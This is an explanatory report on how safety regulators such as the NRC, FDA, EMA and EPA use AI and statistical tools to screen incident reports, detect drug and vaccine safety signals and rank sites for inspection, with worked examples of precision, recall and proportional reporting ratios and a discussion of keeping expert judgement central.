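# Using AI analysis in safety regulation while keeping expert judgement central

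## What safety regulators decide and where AI analysis enters

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether a hazardous activity may go ahead, and on what terms. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Their staff work from incident reports, inspection findings, engineering analyses and clinical trial data, usually more than anyone can read closely. They now use machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system derives its rules from examples, to process some of this material. These systems find patterns in the material and produce flags on reports, clusters of similar events, risk scores, predictions or summaries.

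AI analysis can help a regulator spot a hazard sooner than unaided reading would. It can also end up deciding questions that the law assigns to a person or a commission. How much weight it should get depends first on the decision it informs.

### Four kinds of decision

Regulators' most visible decision is whether to grant permission. A US reactor has traditionally needed a construction permit and then, once built, an operating licence. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 92 of the 94 operating reactors were licensed this way; the other two hold combined licences, which aim to resolve safety issues before construction starts. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing procedures. For a medicine, the company submits its evidence and the FDA approves or refuses the product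 for a stated use.

Permission usually comes with conditions, which let a regulator approve something while some doubts remain. A reactor licence sets binding limits, called technical specifications, on how the plant may run. A medicine may come with a boxed warning, a risk management programme or a requirement that the company run further studies after approval.

Regulators also decide where to focus inspections. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant site and gives each plant a baseline set of inspections. Further inspections depend largely on the Action Matrix, a five-column scale running from full achievement of the safety objectives to unacceptable performance. On 1 July 2025, the NRC had 92 reactors in the best column, two in the next and none in the other three.

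Finally, regulators enforce their rules and withdraw approvals. The NRC can fine a licensee up to $372,240 per violation per day, and it can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. A material false statement to the agency is one ground for revocation. Where public health requires it, an order can take effect at once, before any hearing.

A single case can pass through several of these decisions. In February 2021 the test reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, shut down automatically when detectors picked up high radiation in the exhaust air. A badly seated fuel element had lost cooling and some fuel had melted, although the NRC found no significant radiological consequences for workers or the public. Because the fuel had exceeded a safety limit, NIST needed the NRC's authorisation to restart. NIST concluded from its own investigation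 that the technical specifications had not adequately protected the fuel. The NRC therefore changed the conditions to require a rotational check and a visual inspection after fuel handling, and drew up a supplemental inspection plan. It authorised restart in March 2023 and kept the reactor under enhanced oversight.

### The standards a decision must meet

The NRC authorised that restart on a finding of "reasonable assurance" that the facility would operate safely and within the terms of its licence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) describes the full phrase, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", as the basis of all NRC reactor licensing. Under the NRC's *§ 50.40 Common standards*, the Commission considers whether the procedures, equipment and proposals "collectively" provide reasonable assurance that the applicant will comply with the rules. Because the finding concerns the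 whole file, a strong result from one analysis is not enough to support it.

Regulators can also find reasonable assurance when much is still unknown. In the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, staff found reasonable assurance that the final design would have an adequate safety margin, although they had only a preliminary design. In NRC (2007), a decision on extending the life of the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, a licensing board considered a challenge to the operator's plan for measuring the steel shell around the reactor. The challengers argued that the shell's condition and rate of corrosion were so uncertain that the planned measurements were too infrequent to ensure an adequate margin between them. The board disagreed, finding that the frequency of the ultrasonic measurements, combined with the rest of the operator's programme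 for managing ageing, gave reasonable assurance that the shell would keep the necessary margin.

Under US law, a new drug must be safe and effective for its labelled use. Effectiveness requires "substantial evidence", a test of both the quality and the quantity of the data. The FDA issued new draft guidance on that test, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), in June. Since every drug can do harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) calls this an informed judgement, specific to each case, that considers benefits and risks "with their uncertainties". A toxicity model could estimate the rate of serious side effects perfectly without settling whether that rate is acceptable, because the same rate might be tolerable in a drug for a fatal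 disease with no other treatment and unacceptable in a preventive medicine for healthy people.

### What experts add to a calculation

Here, expert review means assessment by a qualified person who examines the underlying evidence and can reach a different conclusion from the AI analysis. This includes deciding what is relevant. For example, software may match pump failures at two plants because the reports use similar words, and an engineer then has to establish whether the pumps do the same job.

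Reviewers must also notice what is missing. The FDA asks its reviewers to thoroughly understand both the data and the gaps in the data. A six-month trial will not show a harm that takes two years to develop, and a dossier can look clean because nobody made the measurement that would have revealed a problem. Current AI systems can also point out such gaps, but someone must still decide whether a gap is serious enough to delay approval or whether a study after approval would suffice.

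Experts also judge how far to trust a calculation, and regulators were asking them to do so long before machine learning came into use. The operator of Oyster Creek added a three-dimensional computer analysis of the corroded shell to its case. The Commission told its staff to scrutinise the analysis using "expertise and engineering judgment" (NRC, 2009). The agency eventually based its confidence on three separate analyses and an independent engineering committee's review of a factor used in the modelling.

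A decision-maker also has to explain the result in terms that the applicant, the public and sometimes a court can contest. Interested parties can seek a hearing on a reactor licence, usually before a board of one lawyer and two technical members. Reactor applications have also gone to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that reviewed the novel aspects of Long Mott. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a new rule narrows the committee's focus to novel and safety-significant issues, partly to meet faster licensing deadlines. AI is appealing in large part because expert time is scarce.

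### Three routes into the agency

A regulator receives AI output from its own incident surveillance, from the tools its staff use to review files, and from the evidence applicants submit.

In surveillance, an AI system searches reports that plants, hospitals or companies submit continuously. The NRC has planned a language-processing model to help classify the human errors behind reactor events, and has funded research on using machine learning to plan inspections.

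Regulators use file-review tools on individual applications or inspections. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, an inventory from January 2026, lists a system for retrieving and drafting text in licensing and oversight work, and the FDA has language-model tools for its own staff. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that an NRC official credits AI with speeding up reviews. In the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, the NRC's chief AI officer, Scott Flanders, names licensing, inspection, enforcement and even adjudication among the functions where AI could add value.

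When an applicant submits AI analysis, the regulator does not control the model. A drug company might offer a computer prediction that an impurity is harmless, or a reactor operator might offer a model's forecast of how a component will age. The applicant chooses the model and which results to present, and it wants approval. An agency can test its own tools on old cases at any time, but it may have to ask the applicant for data and code before it can test the applicant's model. The nuclear industry will probably submit more such evidence. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) covers an AI assistant offered to commercial plants, and Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as saying that the operators of most US reactors have accepted the chance to use AI in their operations. Plant staff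 may use such assistants to help write documents that they submit as regulatory evidence.

### One score, three roles

However an AI output reaches a regulator, the regulator can use it to find questions, to rank work, or to answer the question it has to decide. One example is emergency diesel generators, which power a reactor's safety equipment when the grid connection fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts "precursors", events that raised the probability of core damage to at least one in a million or increased it by at least that much. In its report on 2024, it counted 16 precursors involving diesel generators in three years. This equalled the highest number on record, but there was no statistically significant trend.

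Suppose a model reads maintenance records and scores each reactor's generators from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to fail to start. One reactor's generators score 0.7.

- **Suggesting a question.** An analyst sees the 0.7 and opens the records. Most of the worrying entries turn out to concern one faulty relay, which the plant replaced last year. The score prompted the inquiry and the records resolved it.
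- **Ranking work.** A regional office has staff for ten extra inspections and sends them to the ten highest scores. The reactor at 0.7 gets a visit. A reactor at 0.3 gets none, and nobody opens its records.
- **Answering the question.** The operator asks permission to test its generators less often. A reviewer refuses because 0.7 is above a cut-off of 0.5. The refusal now rests on a relay that is no longer in the plant.

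The harm from an error depends on how the regulator uses the number. If it only prompts an analyst to look into something, an error wastes the analyst's afternoon. If it ranks cases, an error can leave a real fault unexamined, and if it is taken as the answer, the error becomes the regulator's own. When the decision is whom to inspect, a regulator who follows a ranked list exactly is treating it as the answer. The NRC's baseline inspections limit the harm from a bad ranking because even the lowest-ranked plant is still inspected.

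### Recall, precision and base rate

How often a system will mislead in any of these roles depends on three quantities. For example, a hypothetical office receives 1,000 incident reports, of which 20 actually relate to a hazard, and its system flags 64 of the reports.

| | Truly relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 932 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

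Recall is the share of relevant cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are relevant, here 16 of 64, or 25%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are relevant, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 reports were relevant, and the system caught relevant reports and wrongly flagged others at the same rates as before, it would flag 160 relevant reports and about 39 others. Precision would rise to roughly 80% with no improvement in the system. Serious safety problems tend to be rare, so regulators mostly work with low base rates, which make precision lower. Only two of the 94 US reactors were outside the best Action Matrix column in July 2025, a base rate of about 2%. A system that placed every reactor in the best column would have matched the NRC's assessment 98% of the time but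 had a recall of zero.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Staff who check the 64 flagged reports will soon know the precision, but to estimate recall they must also read unflagged reports, and a small sample may tell them little. If they drew 100 of the 936 unflagged reports at random, they would have about a 64% chance of finding none of the four that the system missed.

### Displacement

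Displacement occurs when AI output settles a matter that an expert is supposed to judge. It is formal when no human decides, for example when the office sets its software to close every unflagged report automatically. It is practical when a human signs off without judging, for example when an officer receives the list of 936 reports each Friday and approves it without opening any of them.

Formal displacement of expert judgement is fairly easy to find because it appears in the procedure or the software settings. It is unlikely at the top of a safety agency, where statutes give officials the final decision. It is more likely in smaller decisions further down, such as closing a report or leaving a plant off an inspection list. The NRC says that it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement. That commitment rules out formal displacement, but whether it prevents displacement in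 practice depends on how reviewers use the output, including how far they fall into automation bias. This is the tendency to rely on automated output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence.

Practical displacement is hard to detect. An officer who read all 936 reports with perfect judgement would agree with the system on 932 of them (99.6%), while an officer who accepted every result without reading any reports would agree on all 936. An auditor who looked only at agreement rates could easily conclude that the two officers were equally careful. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to know which reports each officer had opened and whether each had the time and authority to disagree.

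## Finding safety patterns in incident reports

Drug regulators have used statistics to search incident reports for longer than other regulators. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one user in 50,000, so regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies after a drug is approved. A single report is weak evidence that the drug caused harm, because people taking it may fall ill for other reasons. Many similar reports may form a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new hazard but does not confirm it.

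### The proportional reporting ratio

One of the simplest ways to look for a signal is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention an event with the share for all other drugs. Take a hypothetical drug with 1,000 reports:

| | Mention the event | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| This drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 398,000 | 400,000 |

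PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

A PRR of 6 means that the event makes up six times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. Users of the drug are not necessarily six times as likely to experience the event, because the formula does not include the number of users. The 30 reports would amount to three per thousand users if 10,000 people took the drug and three per million if ten million did, but the PRR would be 6 in both cases. The PRR can also rise when no more people fall ill. If the drug had 500 fewer reports about other complaints, its PRR would be 12.

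*The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) describes the platform that the FDA launched in March 2026 to combine its reports on drugs, vaccines and other products. Visitors must first acknowledge a disclaimer that the data alone cannot be used to establish how often an event occurs or to compare its rate between products.

People also report more when something prompts them to. If a news story brought in 30 more reports of the event, the PRR in the example would rise from 6 to nearly 12. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced a plan that includes paying doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Payment may bring in real cases that busy doctors would not have reported, but it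 will also make reports from before and after the change harder to compare.

Duplicates also distort the ratio, since a doctor, a hospital and a manufacturer may all report the same patient. If 15 of the 30 reports were duplicates, removing them would halve the PRR to about 3. Duplicates are a large problem in EudraVigilance, the database of suspected side effects that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the European Union. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database holds 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases, because one case can produce an initial report and several follow-ups. In 2025 the agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicate cases and created more than twice as many merged "master" reports as in 2024, partly because a revised algorithm identified duplicates more precisely.

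The comparison group can hide a signal, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose 300,000 of the 400,000 other reports concern a rival drug that causes the same event, and 3% of them mention the event, while the remaining 100,000 mention it at the usual rate of 0.5%. The comparison group then contains 9,500 mentions, and the PRR falls to about 1.3 although the first drug's own reports are unchanged. Excluding the rival drug's reports from the comparison brings the PRR back to 6.

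Ratios can also mislead when there are few reports. If chance alone would produce 0.1 reports of a rare event, a single report gives a ratio of 10. Empirical Bayesian methods pull ratios based on few reports towards 1, while barely changing those based on many. In Senate testimony titled *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions*, Wiseman (2026), a critic of both agencies, said that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was to calculate PRRs for COVID-19 vaccines and the FDA was to use the Bayesian method.

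### What machine learning adds

All these statistics depend on someone recording the right product and giving the event the right standard code. Much of the useful detail is in the report's free text, and machine learning helps mainly by making that text searchable and countable. EMA has introduced an algorithm that improves retrieval of pregnancy cases, and its methods group has piloted AI for reviewing literature and adjudicating cases. HHS (2024) listed an FDA machine-learning system for detecting excess safety signals as already in operation. The field is now established enough that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published a report on AI in drug safety in 2025.

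Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator of medicines and medical devices, has tried using AI to correct the codes that manufacturers assign to their own incident reports. According to *Leveraging digital technologies for smarter PMS* (Breisinger, 2025), the agency suspects that some manufacturers vary the level of detail in their codes in ways that mask trends. In the drug example, spreading the 30 reports evenly over three narrower codes would leave 10 under each. If reports on other products still used the original code, its PRR would drop from 6 to 2.

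Swissmedic's prototype, Yuki, shortlists codes by comparing the problem description with earlier ones, and a small language model then picks from the list. Swissmedic's scientific officers compared Yuki's codes with the manufacturers' in 100 cases involving insulin pumps and glucose monitors. They judged both equally accurate in 50 cases, preferred Yuki's in 32 and the manufacturer's in 16, and accepted neither in two. Swissmedic summarises this as 82 points for Yuki and 66 for the manufacturers, but it deliberately chose cases where the two agreed for half the sample, so neither score estimates accuracy on ordinary reports. When the officers had a preference, they chose Yuki's code twice as often as the manufacturer's, which is a more useful result.

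Breisinger also lists planned changes that would leave more to experts. The model would be allowed to give an inconclusive answer, which would send the case to a person. If it chose the code for "no clinical signs, symptoms or conditions", the system would keep the manufacturer's code instead. The AI could then add a suspected injury to the record but not remove one. This is sensible because an invented injury takes some of an expert's time, whereas a deleted one may never be noticed.

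The agency's larger aim is to triage incoming incident reports automatically. Renaudin's presentation lists severity, probability of occurrence, how easily someone would discover the fault, and political relevance among the criteria. A language model can look for signs of severity in a report, but political relevance depends on events outside it, so someone at the agency would have to judge that. In September 2025 Swissmedic still described risk-based triage as a next step. It has worked with the FDA and the Danish regulator on federated learning, a technique for training a shared model without exchanging the confidential reports. Their proof of concept showed that language models can identify relevant risk signals in incident reports.

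Better reading of the reports improves the counts in the PRR table and may reveal patterns that are missing from the codes. But it can't show how many people took the drug or what would have happened to them without it. For that, regulators need other data and a process for deciding which signals are worth investigating further.

### From potential signal to action at the EMA

The EMA's process begins with software, which in 2025 produced 14,555 statistical monitoring reports covering 2,799 active substances, some monthly and others every three or six months. Staff at the EMA and national regulators screen these reports for drug-event pairs that might deserve attention, which the EMA calls potential signals.

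Staff then review each potential signal in detail and validate it if they judge that the evidence warrants further investigation. A second assessor must agree before the signal counts as "confirmed" and goes to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. This assessor is either the rapporteur (the expert who leads on that product) or the member state that leads on that substance. The word "confirmed" is misleading to outsiders, because it means only that the committee should examine whether the drug causes the harm.

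The EMA figures for its own reviews are:

| Result of the EMA's review | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closed without validation | 953 | 894 |
| Kept under monitoring | 83 | 99 |
| Review still under way | 179 | 175 |
| Assessed by the committee | 39 | 33 |
| Total potential signals | 1,254 | 1,201 |

The EMA reviewed 1,254 potential signals and validated 39 of them (*2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*, 2025). That is 3.1%, or 3.6% if the 179 unfinished reviews are left out. The committee assessed 71 confirmed signals in total, but member states had validated the other 32 through their own monitoring. Those 32 were never part of the EMA's 1,254, so dividing 71 by 1,254 (5.7%) does not give a confirmation rate.

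Even the 3.6% figure does not measure the screening's precision. Staff may close a potential signal because the label already lists the side effect, in which case the software found a real but known hazard. A signal that reaches the committee may also turn out not to be a real hazard.

In 2025 the committee assessed 60 signals, 33 validated by the EMA and 27 by member states. It had completed 39 of the assessments by the end of the year, and 21 were still under way. Of the completed assessments, 26 (two-thirds) led to recommended changes to the product information, 12 to continued routine monitoring, and one to a referral, a formal EU review of the product.

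The 26 label changes vary greatly in importance. They include eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib and circulatory shock with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The EMA's process also led to a direct warning to health professionals about a new aspect of a known blood disorder risk with the antipsychotic clozapine. The referral concerned a live chikungunya vaccine and followed reports of older people needing hospital treatment.

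Experts decide what happens at every stage after the screening, so there is little risk of it formally replacing them. The greater risk is that a real hazard never reaches them. Nobody knows how many hazards the screening missed, or how many were among the 894 potential signals that staff closed. The EMA has some protection because it does not rely on the database alone. In 2025, 27% of its potential signals came from scientific literature and 4% from other regulators.

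Having more people search the same database has achieved little. In a pilot that ran from February 2018 to December 2025, companies had to monitor EudraVigilance for selected substances and notify regulators of any signals they validated. They sent 61 standalone notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

### Safety clusters in nuclear inspection findings

Nuclear regulators work with far fewer events than drug regulators, and each event has a long technical narrative. Two NRC projects have applied machine learning to these narratives, one to find patterns that nobody had defined in advance and the other to sort reports into categories staff already used.

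In the inspection-planning study, researchers searched inspection findings from 1998 to 2022 for "safety clusters". Valentin (2024), in *Machine Learning Future Focused Research (FFR) Project Closeout*, defines these as incidents with similar failures and causes that could affect plant safety. If a weakness had appeared at several plants, inspectors could check for it at others.

*Prioritizing Inspections using ML* (Mishkin, Vasquez and colleagues, 2023) describes how the clustering worked partway through the project. A language model first converted each finding into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Other software then compressed the lists, searched for dense groups and labelled each group with typical keywords. One run produced 63 topics from 14,937 findings. The largest topic the paper presents from that run covers fire hazards, with 1,179 findings,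 and a smaller one covers flooding, with 151.

These topics are recognisable, but an inspector already knows that plants have fire hazards. In the sample finding for the fire topic, a plant had stored wood and drums of oil in an electrical room without the required evaluation. Another fire finding might involve a broken extinguisher. The two would share vocabulary but have different causes, and the definition of a safety cluster requires similar causes. In a second run, "diesel" was a keyword for two topics, one on emergency generators and one on the water supply for firefighting. The sample finding for the water supply topic concerned a diesel-driven pump. An engineer would have to decide whether the two topics had any fault in common.

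The method also had difficulty with rare problems. The researchers set a minimum cluster size of 20, so a new fault that had appeared five times at five plants could not form its own cluster. It might have been absorbed into a larger topic or left among the 5,325 findings, 36% of the total, that the software did not assign to any topic. Mishkin and colleagues note that the software can place these findings in their most probable topic. That would make the results tidier but could hide the unusual findings an inspector would most want to see.

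The size of a cluster also doesn't show how dangerous the problem is. A cluster can be large simply because minor breaches of the rules are common. Of the seven sample findings the researchers presented, inspectors had rated at least six as having very low safety significance.

Valentin concluded that some algorithms summarised inspection findings well enough to reduce the workload of oversight staff. Machine learning might also identify safety clusters, but the NRC needed more analysis to judge whether this was practical. The summaries can help even if the clusters have little engineering meaning, because a reader can check a summary against the findings it covers. Before sending inspectors to a plant because of a cluster, the NRC would need evidence that the findings in it share a cause.

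### The NRC's event-report classifier

The other project had a narrower aim. US plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, and agency staff read the reports to identify events in which human performance played a part. Homiack's *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* describes a classifier intended to reduce this reading. The NRC trained it on 14,533 records from 1993 to 2017. Staff had labelled 32% of these records as involving human factors.

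The classifier uses naïve Bayes, a simple method that is fairly transparent because a reviewer can see which words led to a result. It learns how often each word occurs in reports with and without human factors, then combines the evidence from the words in a new report, treating each word as independent of the others. Words such as "crew", "workers" and "briefing" count towards human factors, while "corrosion", "capacitor" and "lightning" count against them.

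Homiack illustrates the effect on an average year's workload of 137 reports:

| | Human factors involved | Not involved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged for reading | 43 | 71 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 45 | 92 | 137 |

Recall is 96% (43 of 45) and precision is 38% (43 of 114). The 17% saving would come from staff skipping the 23 unflagged reports.

The classifier flags most of the reports, which makes its high recall less impressive. About 33% of all 137 reports are relevant, so its precision of 38% is only slightly better than picking reports at random. It is better at choosing which reports to leave out. The 23 reports it left out include two relevant ones, whereas 23 chosen at random would include seven or eight on average.

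Homiack calls the two misses "acceptably low", but whether they are depends on how the NRC uses the results. If staff only want to know whether human error is becoming more common, missing two of 45 cases lowers the count by about 4%. They could correct for that if the loss were stable, but with an average of two misses a year, chance alone would produce five or more in about one year in twenty. If a single report could prompt the agency to act on a dangerous practice at a plant, leaving two unread is a large risk to take to avoid 23 reviews a year, or about two a month.

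It also matters which reports the classifier misses. Suppose a technician fits the wrong capacitor and the operator describes the event almost entirely in terms of the equipment. That wording would make the classifier less likely to label the event as human factors, even though a human error caused the failure. If the classifier regularly missed this kind of event, staff could wrongly conclude that maintenance errors were rare. The training records end in 2017, so later changes in how operators write their reports could cause the classifier to miss other kinds of event.

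The NRC could check what the classifier misses by having staff read all the unflagged reports for the first year. This would mean doing only the 23 reviews that the classifier was meant to save, and staff would learn what the missed reports had in common. They could then read a sample each year. With so few reports, there is little reason to leave any unread unless another NRC reviewer already examines them for safety problems.

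### Hypotheses from vaccine injury reports

A classifier detects something that staff have already defined. HHS is developing a generative AI tool that would suggest new possibilities from reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), one of the most contested collections of incident reports in the United States. The CDC and FDA have run VAERS since 1990. Anyone can submit a report, neither agency verifies the claims before they enter the database, and the reports do not show how many people received each vaccine.

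The tool's official purpose appears to have grown. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an entry in its 2024 AI inventory, describes a project begun in December 2023 to help FDA reviewers run customised queries. HHS classed it as affecting neither rights nor safety. According to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a story first published by WIRED, the 2025 inventory describes a tool that finds patterns in the reports and generates hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines. Unlike a tool that only runs reviewers' queries, one that proposes hypotheses also influences which questions they ask.

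That 2025 inventory, released in early 2026, is the latest published source on the tool's status and listed it as not yet deployed. HHS has since changed the system around the tool. The FDA moved the display of VAERS data to its new platform in March, and the October plan includes an updated monitoring system.

Generating hypotheses is a proper use of VAERS. The database helped reveal a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine and rare cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after the mRNA vaccines. Jesse Goodman, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, told the magazine that language models might detect unknown safety problems. Goodman also expected many false alerts that skilled people would need to follow up, at a time when the CDC has lost many staff. Unlike a PRR, a language model can also write a persuasive explanation for a pattern that is not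 there.

Critics fear that officials will treat the hypotheses as findings, and a recent dispute shows that this can happen without AI. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a long-standing critic of vaccines. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 children whose deaths were among 96 reported to VAERS. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article, points out that the memo offered no clinical evidence. The FDA later released a 73-page review of the deaths by its career scientists, dated 5 December 2025. BioCentury's *Dueling memos are a case study in the politicization of scientific data* (2026) compared the review with the memo and concluded that agency leaders had exaggerated "a real but modest safety signal" to justify sweeping changes in regulation.

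Other critics make the opposite complaint, that officials ignored signals. Johnson (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate's investigations subcommittee, says an FDA data-mining expert, Ana Szarfman, warned colleagues in March 2021 that the agency's method would mask signals for COVID-19 vaccines. According to *Senate Report* (Lucas, 2026), the subcommittee's majority staff report says her alternative method had found dozens of statistically significant signals.

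The statistical criticism is sound. When most new reports concern COVID-19 vaccines, and two of those vaccines cause the same side effect, each can hide the other's signal, as the rival drug did in the earlier example. FDA officials knew this. In a 2023 email that Wiseman reproduces, one explained that they had thought it problematic to use a "brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation. They kept the method they used for all vaccines and acknowledged the limitation in published papers. The CDC's simpler PRR analysis largely avoided the problem because it grouped the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and compared them with non-COVID vaccines, so the choice of comparison group mattered more here than the sophistication of the method.

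It is less clear how much harm the masking did. Wiseman cites a later analysis by Harpaz and colleagues that corrected for it. With the usual alert threshold, the corrected method would have flagged myocarditis for the Moderna vaccine on 18 February 2021, about 14 weeks before officials announced a signal on 27 May. For the Pfizer vaccine, it would have flagged it on 28 May, a day after the announcement. A lower threshold would have moved the Pfizer alert up to 5 March, but lower thresholds also produce more false alerts. Harpaz and colleagues found hundreds of statistical signals in all, and nobody could have known in early 2021 which would prove important.

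Still, FDA staff could have run the new method alongside the old one and used the extra alerts only to decide which medical records to examine first. An unvalidated tool is reasonably safe for this purpose as long as experts have time to check its output and nobody presents that output as a finding.

That last condition is hard to meet when outsiders can obtain the output. In an email published by Senator Ron Johnson's office (2026), a CDC official said they thought the agency "may have asked FDA to stop sending" weekly data-mining results because of public records requests. If so, the CDC's own experts had fewer signals to examine because the agency worried about how others would read them.

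Both complaints concern the stage before anyone has properly tested a signal. Testing usually requires records that show who received a vaccine, who did not, and what happened to each group. FDA scientists and data firms have studied the COVID-19 and shingles vaccines using millions of patient records, and found that serious side effects were very rare. ASCP's *FDA Officials Block Publication Of Studies Supporting Safety Of COVID-19, Shingles Vaccines* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, says that FDA officials blocked publication of several of these studies and that an HHS spokesman confirmed this. Medical journals had already accepted two of the blocked studies.

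## Using risk scores to choose whom to inspect

Incident reports cover only problems that someone noticed and reported. Regulators look for the rest through inspections, but most can visit only a small share of the sites they oversee. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they cover, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). A model that ranks sites by risk can help an agency decide where to send its inspectors.

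### From past inspections to a ranked list

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranks hazardous waste sites this way. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) describes how a University of Chicago team built the model. The team gathered 15 years of records on facilities, including their location, industry and history under several environmental laws. They paired these with the results of past inspections so the software could identify which characteristics tended to precede a severe violation.

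Greenstone illustrates the method with a decision tree. The tree splits facilities by whether anyone inspected them in the last year, then by details such as whether they broke the rules in the last five years or shipped more than five tons of waste. Each path ends in a prediction, and a "random forest" combines the predictions of many trees.

The team tested the model by training it on data from 2000 to 2013, using it to predict violations in 2014, and comparing the predictions with what inspectors found that year. The finished model scores every facility on how likely an inspection is to find a severe violation, and sorting the facilities by score produces the list.

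This list shows inspectors where to go, but they still need to know what to look for. The NRC has worked on this problem with its safety clusters and a classifier that matches its notices to the industry with the relevant inspection procedures. Carneal, Speer and colleagues put the classifier's accuracy at 65–70% in *NRC Operating Experience Artificial Intelligence Workshop*.

The ranking also depends on which outcome the agency chose to predict. The sites where inspectors are most likely to find a violation may not be the most dangerous, and a visit to the most dangerous sites may not change anything.

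### Simulated gains

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces for inspection if they had reported high injury rates two years earlier. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked the sites at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random selection to measure how inspections affect injuries. They compared 6,977 cases in which the software picked a workplace with 9,164 in which it did not, and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

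The 9% figure estimates the effect of an actual visit. Four years after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces the software picked and 28% of the others, and injuries in the two groups differed by only about 3.5%. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports a 3% difference in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. It calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" because the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

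The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Workplaces chosen | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's actual programme |
|---|---:|
| Highest average injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times |
| Highest injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest benefit from inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times |

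The first rule achieves at least three-quarters of the gain without machine learning. Injury rates fluctuate from year to year, so OSHA's list included workplaces with just one bad year. Averaging over four years removes much of that noise. An agency considering a complex model should compare it with a simple rule like this one as well as with its current practice.

An earlier simulation by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks of Stanford University predicted larger gains. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes their work on the Clean Water Act, which covers more than 300,000 facilities. Regulators inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year. The researchers trained models on past inspections, scored every facility and simulated four ways of reallocating the visits. With the fewest constraints, they predicted that inspectors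 would catch seven times as many violations as under current practice. With constraints that a real agency is more likely to face, such as a minimum chance of inspection for every facility, they predicted only twice as many.

### Gains in the field

The EPA's hazardous waste model has the best field evidence. Simulations suggested that it would find about 50% more severe violations than the agency's own choices, but regulators remained unconvinced, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab. The researchers proposed a field test. Over several years, the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect, according to a seminar abstract from Bay Area Science. In preliminary results, the hit rate was 22% for the EPA's choices and 40% for the model's. The research team's paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, reports a 79% improvement, compared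 with 46% in its simulation. The EPA has since adopted the model nationwide.

Greenstone calculated that if the model had chosen all of the EPA's roughly 1,190 hazardous waste inspections in 2017, inspectors would have found 214 additional severe violators. This assumes that the 40% hit rate would hold for all the inspections, but in the test the model chose only half the sites. An agency that lets a model choose every site must go further down its ranking, where the hit rate will probably be lower.

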